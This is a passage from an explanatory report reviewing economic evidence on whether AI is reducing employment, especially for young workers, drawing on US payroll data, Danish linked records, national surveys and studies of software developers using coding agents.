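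To test the idea, they had an OpenAI model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge and for tacit knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. Employment of older workers grew faster in occupations where tacit knowledge matters more. When they control for education, the result for older workers holds, but the result for young workers is no longer statistically significant. The codified knowledge score may therefore mostly measure whether a job requires a degree.

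The November 2025 version adds three possible explanations that don't depend on what young people know. AI may allow a senior employee to handle more work without a junior's help. Firms have little reason to train beginners who may soon leave for a competitor, so training may be the first investment they give up when AI offers an alternative. Not hiring someone is also easier than dismissing someone.

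Experience seems to protect workers less in occupations where fewer than 30% have a degree. In these occupations, employment in exposed and less exposed jobs has diverged for workers up to age 30. This may be because some of these jobs offer less to learn through practice.

### Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is a more likely cause than AI. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and benefits if the public does not blame AI for lost jobs, but others can check the data behind their argument. In more than 238 million US job advertisements, vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT came out. The Federal Reserve was then beginning its fastest series of interest rate increases in forty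 years.

They also find the speed of the decline implausible. Almost half of the fall in young software and customer service employment had happened by June 2023. A version of ChatGPT with data protection for companies was not available until that August, and in the last quarter of 2023 fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI within six months to produce goods or services.

Their third point is that a hiring freeze applied equally to all ages would look as if it targeted the young, because it shrinks the youngest group most. In an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or dismissals would cut the 22-to-25 age group by a quarter, since the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would join. An older group would also lose its oldest members, but younger colleagues would move up to replace them. In the job advertisements,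 junior and senior vacancies in exposed occupations did fall roughly in parallel, and junior ones stabilized sooner.

The aging effect is real, so the fact that older workers are unaffected is weaker evidence that AI is the cause. But aging and the 2022 slump alone can't explain a gap that is still growing in 2026. By June 2026 almost everyone in the 22-to-25 group had turned 22 after ChatGPT came out, so hiring in exposed occupations must have remained weak for years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the same gap appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and less exposed occupations differ less in how much they depend on new recruits.

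They are also wary of job advertisements, because AI makes it easier for employers to post vacancies they have little intention of filling. In ADP's records of actual hires, the share of juniors fell further between 2019 and 2025 in more exposed occupations, by an additional 1.06 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. Almost half of that additional decline had already appeared in 2022, which supports the critics' argument.

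The two sides disagree about which jobs are sensitive to interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet note that about 38% of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI are in information, finance and professional services, which they consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use estimates for each occupation by Zens, Böck and Zörner, and find that exposed occupations tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to interest rates but hardly exposed to AI.

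They then compared employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed groups, at firms with records since January 2018, and adjusted it for other features of the occupations. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors:

| Adjusted for | Difference in growth, in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
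| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap. This is limited evidence, because the sensitivity estimates predate 2020, mainly reflect goods-producing industries and do not distinguish workers by age. The timing is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation, since rates stabilized and then fell while the gap kept growing. The end of the technology boom does not explain the gap either. In a similar comparison that starts in 2021, the gap is 19.3 points for all occupations, 19.0 without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms.

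Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen nevertheless accepted part of the critics' argument about timing. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they conceded that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 under the stricter, within-firm method, and that other factors probably explain at least some of the earlier losses. A 2024 start is also easier to reconcile with AI, because companies had more time to buy and install it.

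A general shortage of openings remains a possible cause. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo still attributed the trouble at entry level to firms doing little hiring or firing. Brynjolfsson answered, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." A lasting gap is evidence against a brief shock, but it doesn't identify AI as the cause.

### Trends that began before ChatGPT

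Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had already risen and fallen relative to the least exposed before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. When the pandemic closed restaurants and hotels in 2020, office staff could work from home. Young people's employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed group, compared with 2018–2019, but this gain had disappeared by November 2022.

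The relative position of the exposed group has fallen by about 30 points since its peak in mid-2020. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those points to the end of the pandemic boom. They argue that a return to normal would have stopped at the group's old level, but the other 17 points took it below that.

That is a fair point, but their numbers also show no clear acceleration. The exposed group lost 13 points in the roughly 29 months before ChatGPT and 17 in the 43 months after it, or about 0.4 points a month in both periods. If AI became the cause in 2023 or 2024, the decline continued at almost the same speed. This could be a coincidence, since the reopening of restaurants explains much of the decline in the first period but can't explain the last two years. Or a slower change, such as a long decline in demand for young office workers, could have contributed throughout.

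Remote work is one possible explanation, because it makes beginners harder to train. Lambert and Schindler found that it accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on ADP's records, but the link with AI exposure became stronger when they included remote work. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and defined juniors by role rather than age, so the disagreement may come from the data.

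### The result shrinks with education

Education is the most serious problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of workers with a degree, the difference between the most and least exposed groups falls by about half, from 17.9 points to 9.1. In the larger sample of firms with records since 2021, it falls from 19.3 points to 5.9 and is no longer statistically significant.

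Young graduates may be having a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI. For instance, those who were students during the pandemic may have learned less. In that case, the adjustment correctly removes this effect, and the smaller figure is better. Alternatively, AI may be hurting graduates in particular because it is best at what people learn in college. The adjustment would then remove part of the effect it is meant to isolate, and the larger figure would be better.

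It is hard to decide between them from the data, because exposure and education overlap so much. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates, so there are no graduate jobs with very low exposure to compare with the exposed ones. Among occupations in which at least 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with little difference by exposure. That favors the first interpretation. But in occupations with few graduates, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and a problem with college education can't explain that.

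### A smaller gap in national surveys

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether the gap holds across the whole economy using the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau survey that is much larger than the monthly one but only has results up to 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, and the true difference could be zero. In the ADP data, the gap was 13.2 points over the same period. Counting only full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, hardly changed the survey result.

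The disagreement is concentrated in one part of the economy:

| Sector | Difference in ADP data, in percentage points | Difference in the national survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The two sources give similar results for the sector with the most typical office work, although the survey's margin of error runs from −35 to −7 points. The decline among young office workers is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to ADP's customers. But in schools, hospitals and government, the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster for the young, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights answers. Without weights, the national gap widens from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far smaller than the gap in ADP's data.

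Other official data are also mixed. Census Bureau records from employers show a similar pattern by age and industry, but *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026.

The firms in the study are also unrepresentative. They are larger than average, and few have under ten employees. Too many are manufacturers and wholesalers, and too few are shops and restaurants. A larger share of their workers are in exposed occupations than in the economy as a whole. The main analysis keeps only firms that survived the whole period, which favors successful ones. Employment at these firms grew by 6.3%, about twice the national rate of 3.1%. The pattern looks similar when Brynjolfsson and colleagues include firms that enter or leave the records, but this check still leaves out firms that never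 used ADP.

A young programmer whom a large company doesn't hire may find work at a startup that is missing from the payroll data. The data would then show a lost job when employment had only shifted between firms. Checking this would require frequent records of all US employment that include each worker's age and occupation. Each official source lacks at least one of these features.

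## Unemployment surveys and national employment records

Denmark has employment records that the United States lacks. Its tax authorities register every employee's pay, hours, occupation and workplace each month, and Statistics Denmark can link these records to a person's age and survey answers. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used the linked data to test whether people who use AI chatbots at work have fared differently from similar people who don't. They found no measurable effect on pay or hours by December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, and could rule out an average effect of more than 2%.

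US household surveys show no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers either. But in several countries, fewer young people are getting jobs in exposed occupations. Both findings can be true, because most of these tests would miss a hiring slowdown that affects only beginners.

### Danish chatbot users and their pay

Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete answers each time. The second survey, which supplies most of the results, covered 7,000 workplaces. The respondents came from 11 highly exposed occupations, which account for about a fifth of all hours worked in Denmark. They were teachers, clerks, software developers, IT support staff, lawyers and other legal staff, accountants, financial advisors, marketers, journalists, and people working in human resources or customer service.

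Only about 22% of those invited answered, and they could differ from the rest. To check, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the prize for taking part from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. The additional people attracted by larger prizes used chatbots about as much as the others. That is reassuring, but even the largest prize raised the response rate by only three or four percentage points, so most people still didn't answer.

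The method is difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups' outcomes changed over the same period. In December 2024, chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9% more than comparable non-users whose employers did not encourage them. The gap was about the same in November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves roughly zero.

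Humlum and Vestergaard made the same kind of comparison between workplaces that encourage chatbot use, which employ 43% of the workers, and workplaces that don't:

| Outcome | Groups compared | Estimated effect | Effects ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and hours | Users and non-users | About zero | Above 2% |
| Total employment | Workplaces that encourage use and others | About zero | Above 2% |
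| Share of workers aged 22 to 25 | Workplaces that encourage use and others | About zero | Above a third of a percentage point |
| Monthly job creation and destruction | Workplaces that encourage use and others | About zero | Above 0.5% of employment |

In May 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* had ruled out effects on pay and hours larger than 1%, so the newer estimate leaves more room for an effect. Humlum and Vestergaard still find none among people who use chatbots every day or report saving more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations shows a significant effect on pay, although the estimates for single occupations are much less precise. Rigid pay scales don't explain the result, since it is the same for software developers, who negotiate their own pay, as for teachers, whose pay mostly follows central agreements.

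Users reported saving about 3% of their working hours on average, or 14 minutes in an eight-hour day. The savings ranged from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. The study rules out a 3% rise in users' pay, which would have matched the time saved.

The Danish results can't rule out staff cuts in proportion to the time chatbots saved, which was about 3% of users' working hours. About 60% of respondents had used a chatbot at work, so even if employers had turned all the saved time into lower staffing, they would have needed only about 1.8% fewer hours. Encouragement raises the share of users by about 36 percentage points, so the difference between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't would be smaller still, at about 1.1%. The results are therefore strong evidence against large job losses from the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but not against small ones,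 and they provide little evidence about newer AI agents that do whole tasks.

Among users who saved time, 85% said they spent it on other tasks and fewer than 10% on longer breaks. About 17% of users took on entirely new tasks where employers promoted chatbots, compared with about 8% where they did not. Much of the new work consists of checking what AI produces or fitting it into existing routines. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work, mostly because their students use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that employers have so far responded to AI by rearranging tasks rather than changing the number of staff.

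Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation since November 2022, especially to IT support and office work. Chatbots may have helped them do unfamiliar work, but people new to an occupation may also have more use for a chatbot. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish employees. This gap overstates any benefit from AI because people often change jobs for better pay, and the comparison group includes everyone who did not switch.

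### Fewer young Danes in exposed jobs

Denmark has a milder version of the pattern behind the 19% gap in US payrolls. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen in several exposed occupations, including software development, law and marketing. Across all 11 exposed occupations, this age group's share of employment was about 8% in October 2022 and about 0.6 percentage points lower by December 2024. These occupations employed some 425,000 people, so the decline amounts to roughly 2,600 jobs.

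Unlike the US payroll data, the Danish data show which employers promote AI, and the decline is no steeper at those workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that AI adoption could explain at most about 600 lost jobs, just under a quarter of the decline. This assumes that every workplace that encourages chatbots had the largest loss their margin of error allows, which would have lowered the national share by 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points.

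This is the most direct evidence that employers' use of AI did not cause most of the fall in young employment, at least in Denmark until 2024. Its main weakness is that both groups of employers recruit in the same labor market. If every firm, with or without chatbots, stopped hiring beginners because it expected AI to do junior work soon, young employment would fall equally in both groups and the comparison would show no effect. Economists call this inability to detect a shared change the "missing intercept" problem.

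Humlum and Vestergaard give three reasons to think that any shared effect is small. The exposed occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark has stayed at about 20%. Among non-users, 99.5% say AI has not affected their earnings. In their economic model, firms that adopt AI affect other firms only by changing their own pay or hiring, and the adopting firms have changed neither.

These arguments are good for pay and total employment but weaker for beginners. Everyone in the survey had a job when Statistics Denmark drew the sample in June 2024, so the survey left out applicants who had not found work. Older workers may have kept total hours stable even if beginners worked less. The model also doesn't cover employers who stop hiring because of what they expect from AI, before they use it. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes and the state of the economy as possible causes of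 the decline. If freezes are the cause, expectations about AI are reducing junior hiring before AI can do the work, and warnings like Amodei's may contribute.

In the comparison group, where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, 41% of workers had still used a chatbot at work.

### Unemployment and job entry in the United States

The main US source is the monthly Current Population Survey. Massenkoff and McCrory, who work for Anthropic, used it to compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30% who have none. Unemployment has risen slightly more in the exposed group since the release of ChatGPT, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

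They estimate that the test would detect a difference of about one percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group was about 3%, so a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled it to 6% would be visible. If the most exposed tenth of all workers lost their jobs, the group's rate would reach 43% and the national rate 13%. Nothing like that has happened. But the group is a quarter of the US labor force, so one percentage point is more than 400,000 people, and the test could miss job losses approaching that number.

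SIEPR finds a similar result using a different measure of exposure. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth, which looks like a general weakening of the labor market. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) also finds little or no effect on unemployment in exposed US occupations, and an increase in earnings.

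The same paper cites Dominski and Lee (2025), who used this survey but scored exposure in a way that changes over time. They found that rising exposure went together with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Whether economists find an effect may therefore depend partly on how they measure exposure.

Massenkoff and McCrory also measured hiring by the share of 22- to 25-year-olds who start a new job each month. The share starting one in an unexposed occupation stayed at about 2% a month. The share entering the most exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024, by about half a percentage point. On average since ChatGPT's release, entry into exposed jobs was 14% lower than in 2022. They found no such fall among workers over 25.

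The estimated 14% fall is only just statistically significant. The true fall could be anywhere from nearly nothing to about 28%, and a 10% fall would probably have gone undetected. Surveys also record job changes less reliably than employment status. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that hiring had slowed in their study of payroll data.

### A stable mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracks the share of US workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share in the most threatened occupations should be falling. In an article for Brookings, the lab's researchers reported that the occupational mix had remained broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, to about August 2025. Humlum and Vestergaard cite the lab's update for November and December 2025 as further evidence that employment in US occupations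 exposed to AI has not diverged from employment in other occupations.

This is a good test for the disappearance of whole occupations but a poor one for the loss of junior jobs, because an accounting firm that hires an experienced accountant instead of a graduate employs the same number of accountants. The shortfall of young workers in the Stanford payroll data is less than 1% of everyone in the sample, so even if all the missing workers moved into other occupations, the mix would shift by less than one percentage point.

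### France, Canada and Britain

The Banque de France reports in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen.

The evidence for blaming AI is weaker in Canada. A study by Statistics Canada, the national statistics office, found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). This suggests that the job market is weak for young people in general, although AI could still be responsible for part of the decline in exposed jobs.

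In Britain, Klein Teeselink (2025) found that firms whose staff were more exposed to AI reduced employment after the release of ChatGPT, mainly in junior positions. Klein Teeselink ranked firms by the kind of work they do, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study asked whether employers had adopted AI, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A British software company counts as exposed even if it has never bought an AI tool, and its hiring may have fallen because of higher interest rates or the end of the technology boom. The British study is therefore more like the Stanford one and is open to the same objections.

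### Fewer openings or different duties

Employers can also adapt to AI by changing what a job involves. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, looked for such changes in US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They sampled 9.4 million of more than 188 million advertisements, had a language model list the tasks in each, and scored each advertisement by how many of its tasks generative AI could speed up substantially.

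Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer of the exposed jobs or because they describe the same jobs differently. Suppose half of all advertisements are for paralegals, with an exposure of 60%, and half are for nurses, with 20%. The average is 40%. Later, paralegals make up only 40% of advertisements and their exposure is 50%, so the average is 32%. The eight-point fall breaks down as follows:

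- The shift from paralegals to nurses, at the old exposure scores, lowers the average by 4 points.
- The change in paralegals' duties, at their old share of advertisements, lowers it by 5 points.
- The overlap adds 1 point back, because the change in duties now applies to fewer advertisements.

Wang and colleagues made this calculation for every combination of occupation, industry and seniority. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, the shift in hiring accounted for 52% of the decline in exposure, changed duties for 39.5% and the overlap for the remaining 8.5%. For senior jobs, the shift in hiring accounted for 71% of the decline. For junior jobs, all three parts mattered, so beginners may find fewer openings in some occupations and different work in those that remain.

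The large share attributed to changed duties fits the Danish finding that employers rearrange tasks. It also means that studies that use fixed exposure scores miss much of the adjustment. But an employer can rewrite an advertisement, perhaps with a chatbot, without changing the job. Exposure in the advertisements also peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started the decline. Because the method measures the mix of advertisements, it would miss even a large fall in hiring if all jobs were affected equally.

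### How a hiring slowdown disappears in an average

Suppose a group of 1,000 people in exposed office jobs includes 80 aged 22 to 25, the same share as in Denmark. If a tenth of the young people's jobs disappear and all eight people look for similar work, unemployment in the group rises by about 0.8 percentage points. Losing those jobs is a serious setback for people of that age, but the rise in unemployment is smaller than the one point Massenkoff and McCrory could detect.

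The measured increase would probably be smaller, because the survey doesn't count graduates as unemployed office workers if they have never worked, return to university or take a job in a café. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, finds that new graduates from the majors most exposed to AI had a 5-point fall in initial employment and a 13% fall in earnings, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Such moves lower graduates' average pay without raising unemployment.

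Headcounts also change slowly when hiring falls. If the 80 young workers are spread evenly over four years of age, about 20 beginners join each year. A 14% fall in hiring, the US estimate for exposed jobs, means about three fewer recruits a year. After two years, the firm's staff is about 0.6% smaller. If nobody else fills the posts, the reduction takes about seven years to reach the 2% that the Danish study could detect.

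The Danish records end in December 2024, when the decline in the Stanford study had only recently become significant under its stricter method. The US gap has since widened, and far more people use AI at work. If the slowdown in hiring lasts, employment in exposed occupations should also fall among 28-year-olds by the end of the decade, as the beginners who were not hired in 2024 reach that age.

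## Software developers

Two months after the Danish records end, Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets its AI write and run programs on its own. Software developers have since adopted such agents faster than other office workers, so their occupation offers the earliest evidence of what happens to jobs when AI can do whole tasks. Developers now write far more code but release only somewhat more software. Their total employment was still growing in early 2026, although the youngest developers have fared worse.

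### What coding agents do

GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding tool, came out in 2022 and suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. In late 2026 a developer can describe a fault or a new feature in ordinary language and leave an agent to find the relevant files, change them, run the program and correct its own mistakes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of the company's computing jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a few lines of text about the problem. Claude tried one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

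Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May 2026. In April, Google's chief executive said AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still approve that code. Both companies sell coding tools, and other companies probably use AI less.

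The share is also rising quickly outside the AI companies. On GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, agents drafted more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). A pull request is a proposed change that other developers can inspect before adding it to a program. The number drafted by agents rose about sixfold, to 110 million, so the total number of pull requests must have more than doubled in six months. The supply of useful software probably did not grow nearly that fast, so pull request counts are becoming a worse measure of output.

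### From a slowdown to a doubling

Early trials of AI coding tools gave contradictory results. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Each company gave a code-completion tool to a randomly chosen group of these developers. Those with the tool finished 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most.

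In the first half of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The trial covered 246 tasks from 16 developers' own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. The developers believed that AI had made them faster.

That result is now out of date, but METR has found it hard to replace. From August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, but in both cases the true effect could be zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, because 30–50% of the developers left out tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that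 would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off other developers.

Developers' own estimates are much higher. The 349 technical workers METR (2026) surveyed in early 2026 reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive chart of their data. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their speed.

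*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a company's records rather than such impressions. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output of pull requests within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The study covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the earlier level.

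AI may not account for all of that increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same month, they could attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to a developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase appeared among all developers at once in early 2026 and could come from better AI models, automated review or something unrelated. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5–26% and light users gained nothing, but more productive people may simply use AI more. In code begun before 2022, the gain was only 12% and could be due to chance.

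The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because AI tends to write longer code than people do for the same purpose. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. However, this measure would not detect code that works today but is hard to maintain in three years.

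### Where the gain is lost

A company earns nothing from code until customers use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how far the gains from AI carry through to finished software, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users now use AI privately. These are the combined effects of three generations of tools, from code completion to agents that work unattended:

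| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions of a program) | 1.3 times |

The 180% increase in commits is the sum of separate estimates for the three generations. Part of it may reflect busy periods, when people often pick up new tools. To check, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. That is far too small to explain the 180% increase, but it leaves more doubt about the 30% rise in releases. The data on adopters end in December 2025, before the latest agents were released.

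Anthropic's own figures need the same caution. Its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR (2026) estimates that the increase still implies more than twice the output per researcher. If coding was half the job, the other half went no faster, and the two parts multiply together, then eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful because a 17-fold increase in lines in the GitHub data came with 30% more releases.

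Review is the best-documented bottleneck. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that developers in open-source projects also closed most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI without any explicit review.

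The broadest evidence is in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses records from 718 companies up to March 2026. After companies adopted coding agents, their developers submitted 23% more pull requests, but reviews took longer and more of the changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in the number of finished work items and could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They measured from the date a company adopted the agents, so their averages include developers who rarely used them.

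Testing removes some of the remaining gain. Anthropic found that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot. That is useful, but the other two-thirds would still have reached users, so someone has to look for such bugs in other ways.

Someone also has to decide what to build. Anthropic says that Claude can match skilled people at running a well-defined experiment but remains clearly worse at choosing goals. A team that takes a month to discover that customers don't want a feature gains little from having written it in a day. But faster coding lets a team try more ideas, so AI may eventually speed up this stage too.

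The last limit is customer demand. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, had grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any of the four, and a larger share of the new apps attracted almost no users. People have limited time to spend on their phones. Demand may be less limited for software that businesses write for themselves or sell to one another, which these marketplaces leave out.

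The bottlenecks are also moving. Code completion helped only with typing, but agents now prepare whole pull requests and review others. If companies come to trust automated review, much more of the additional code could reach customers within a year or two.

### Employment, advertisements and pay

Developers have not lost jobs on a large scale. SIEPR cites Federal Reserve research from March 2026 showing that employment in occupations with a lot of coding was still growing, but more slowly than before. In the year to July 2026, job advertisements for developers grew faster than those for other occupations.

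That year of above-average growth in advertisements started from a low level and may be a partial recovery. On the job site Indeed, advertisements for US software developers more than doubled between February 2020 and early 2022, but by early 2025 they were about a third below their pre-pandemic level.

BLS projected that the number of software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers would grow 15% from about 1.9 million in 2024 to 2034, compared with about 3% for all occupations. It projected a 6% fall for computer programmers, a much smaller group of about 120,000. BLS classifies programmers as mainly turning other people's designs into code, while developers also work out what users need and design the system. The distinction resembles the one between accounting clerks and accountants. Programmers' observed exposure of 75% therefore describes a small group whose work is unusually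 easy to hand to AI. BLS made these projections when agents were new, so they are weak evidence about the 2030s.

Employment trends among developers differ by age, which the averages do not show. An early version of the Stanford payroll study found that by July 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older developers has held steady or grown, according to SIEPR's summary of the same data, which runs into 2026.

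Pay shows no comparable change. Median pay in May 2024 was about $133,000 a year for developers and $99,000 for programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay has hardly changed, but their finding covers all occupations exposed to AI and excludes the company stock that makes up much of developers' income at large technology companies.

### AI or the end of the boom

Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022, when borrowing was cheap and people spent more time online. Most of the fall in job advertisements for developers came in 2022 and 2023, as interest rates rose. AI is very unlikely to have caused that fall, because the main coding tool of the period completed lines of code and, Demirer and colleagues estimate, raised software releases by 10%. Advertisements began to recover in 2025, when far more capable agents arrived, whereas one would expect them to fall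 if companies were replacing developers with agents.

The end of the hiring boom explains less about young developers. A company that hired too many people in 2021 could easily do without new graduates in 2023, but by 2026 many of the extra staff will have left. Excluding computer occupations also barely changes the gap in the Stanford payroll data. This also counts somewhat against the AI explanation, since one might expect the gap to shrink more without the people who use AI most. But computer occupations may be too small a part of the exposed group to change its average much.

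Comparing companies by when they adopted AI avoids some of these problems, because the boom and interest rates affected early and late adopters alike. Chen and Stratton found that adopting agents had no measurable effect on a company's total employment, and they ruled out a fall of more than 2.9%. For engineers alone, they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. Their results allow for an increase in a company's output of at most 12%. If each engineer produced that much more, the company could do the same work with about 11% fewer engineers, a cut that the study could have missed. The results are therefore good evidence against mass layoffs, but they don't rule out smaller losses.

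The company in He and colleagues' study seems to have grown. Its pull requests rose to 3.1 times their previous number while output per developer rose to 2.09 times its previous level, which implies that about 50% more people were contributing code. Some of them may have been managers, whose output rose most after they adopted AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that smaller companies were more likely than large ones to expect AI to add technical jobs. Large companies more often expected to cut routine clerical work.

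### Growing demand or replacement

Finished software has not become much cheaper to produce, so the evidence doesn't yet support any optimists who cite developers as proof that cheaper work creates its own demand. If each developer releases 30% more software, demand needs to grow by only 30% for every developer to keep a job. Where output has hardly risen, as at the companies Chen and Stratton studied, employment would hold up even if demand had not grown at all. So far, bottlenecks in review, testing and planning have protected developers' jobs at least as much as demand for software has.

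If those bottlenecks loosened enough for finished output per developer to double, and customers wanted only 50% more software, companies would need a quarter fewer developers. The price of AI would do little to hold back such a change. At the company that had set the doubling target, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer a month in April 2026, or about $10,000 a year, less than 8% of a typical US developer's pay.

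Replacement fits the experience of young developers better, though the evidence is not conclusive. Beginners used to learn by fixing small bugs and writing simple functions, and agents now do both. But a study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between the gains of junior and senior engineers. If AI raises the output of both, a company that hires only experienced people is making a decision about training and risk as well as about what AI can do.

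### Why law, finance and administration may differ

AI has an unusual advantage in software because a computer can check much of the work. An agent can run a program's tests within minutes, see what failed and try again. A lawyer, by contrast, may not learn for years whether a contract clause holds up in court. *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), a review of economic research, describes Daron Acemoglu's distinction between tasks with an objective test of success, which AI can learn easily, and tasks that require judgment about their context. Mistakes in code are also easier to undo, since a developer can restore the previous version of a program, but a company can't take back a payment or a letter to a client.

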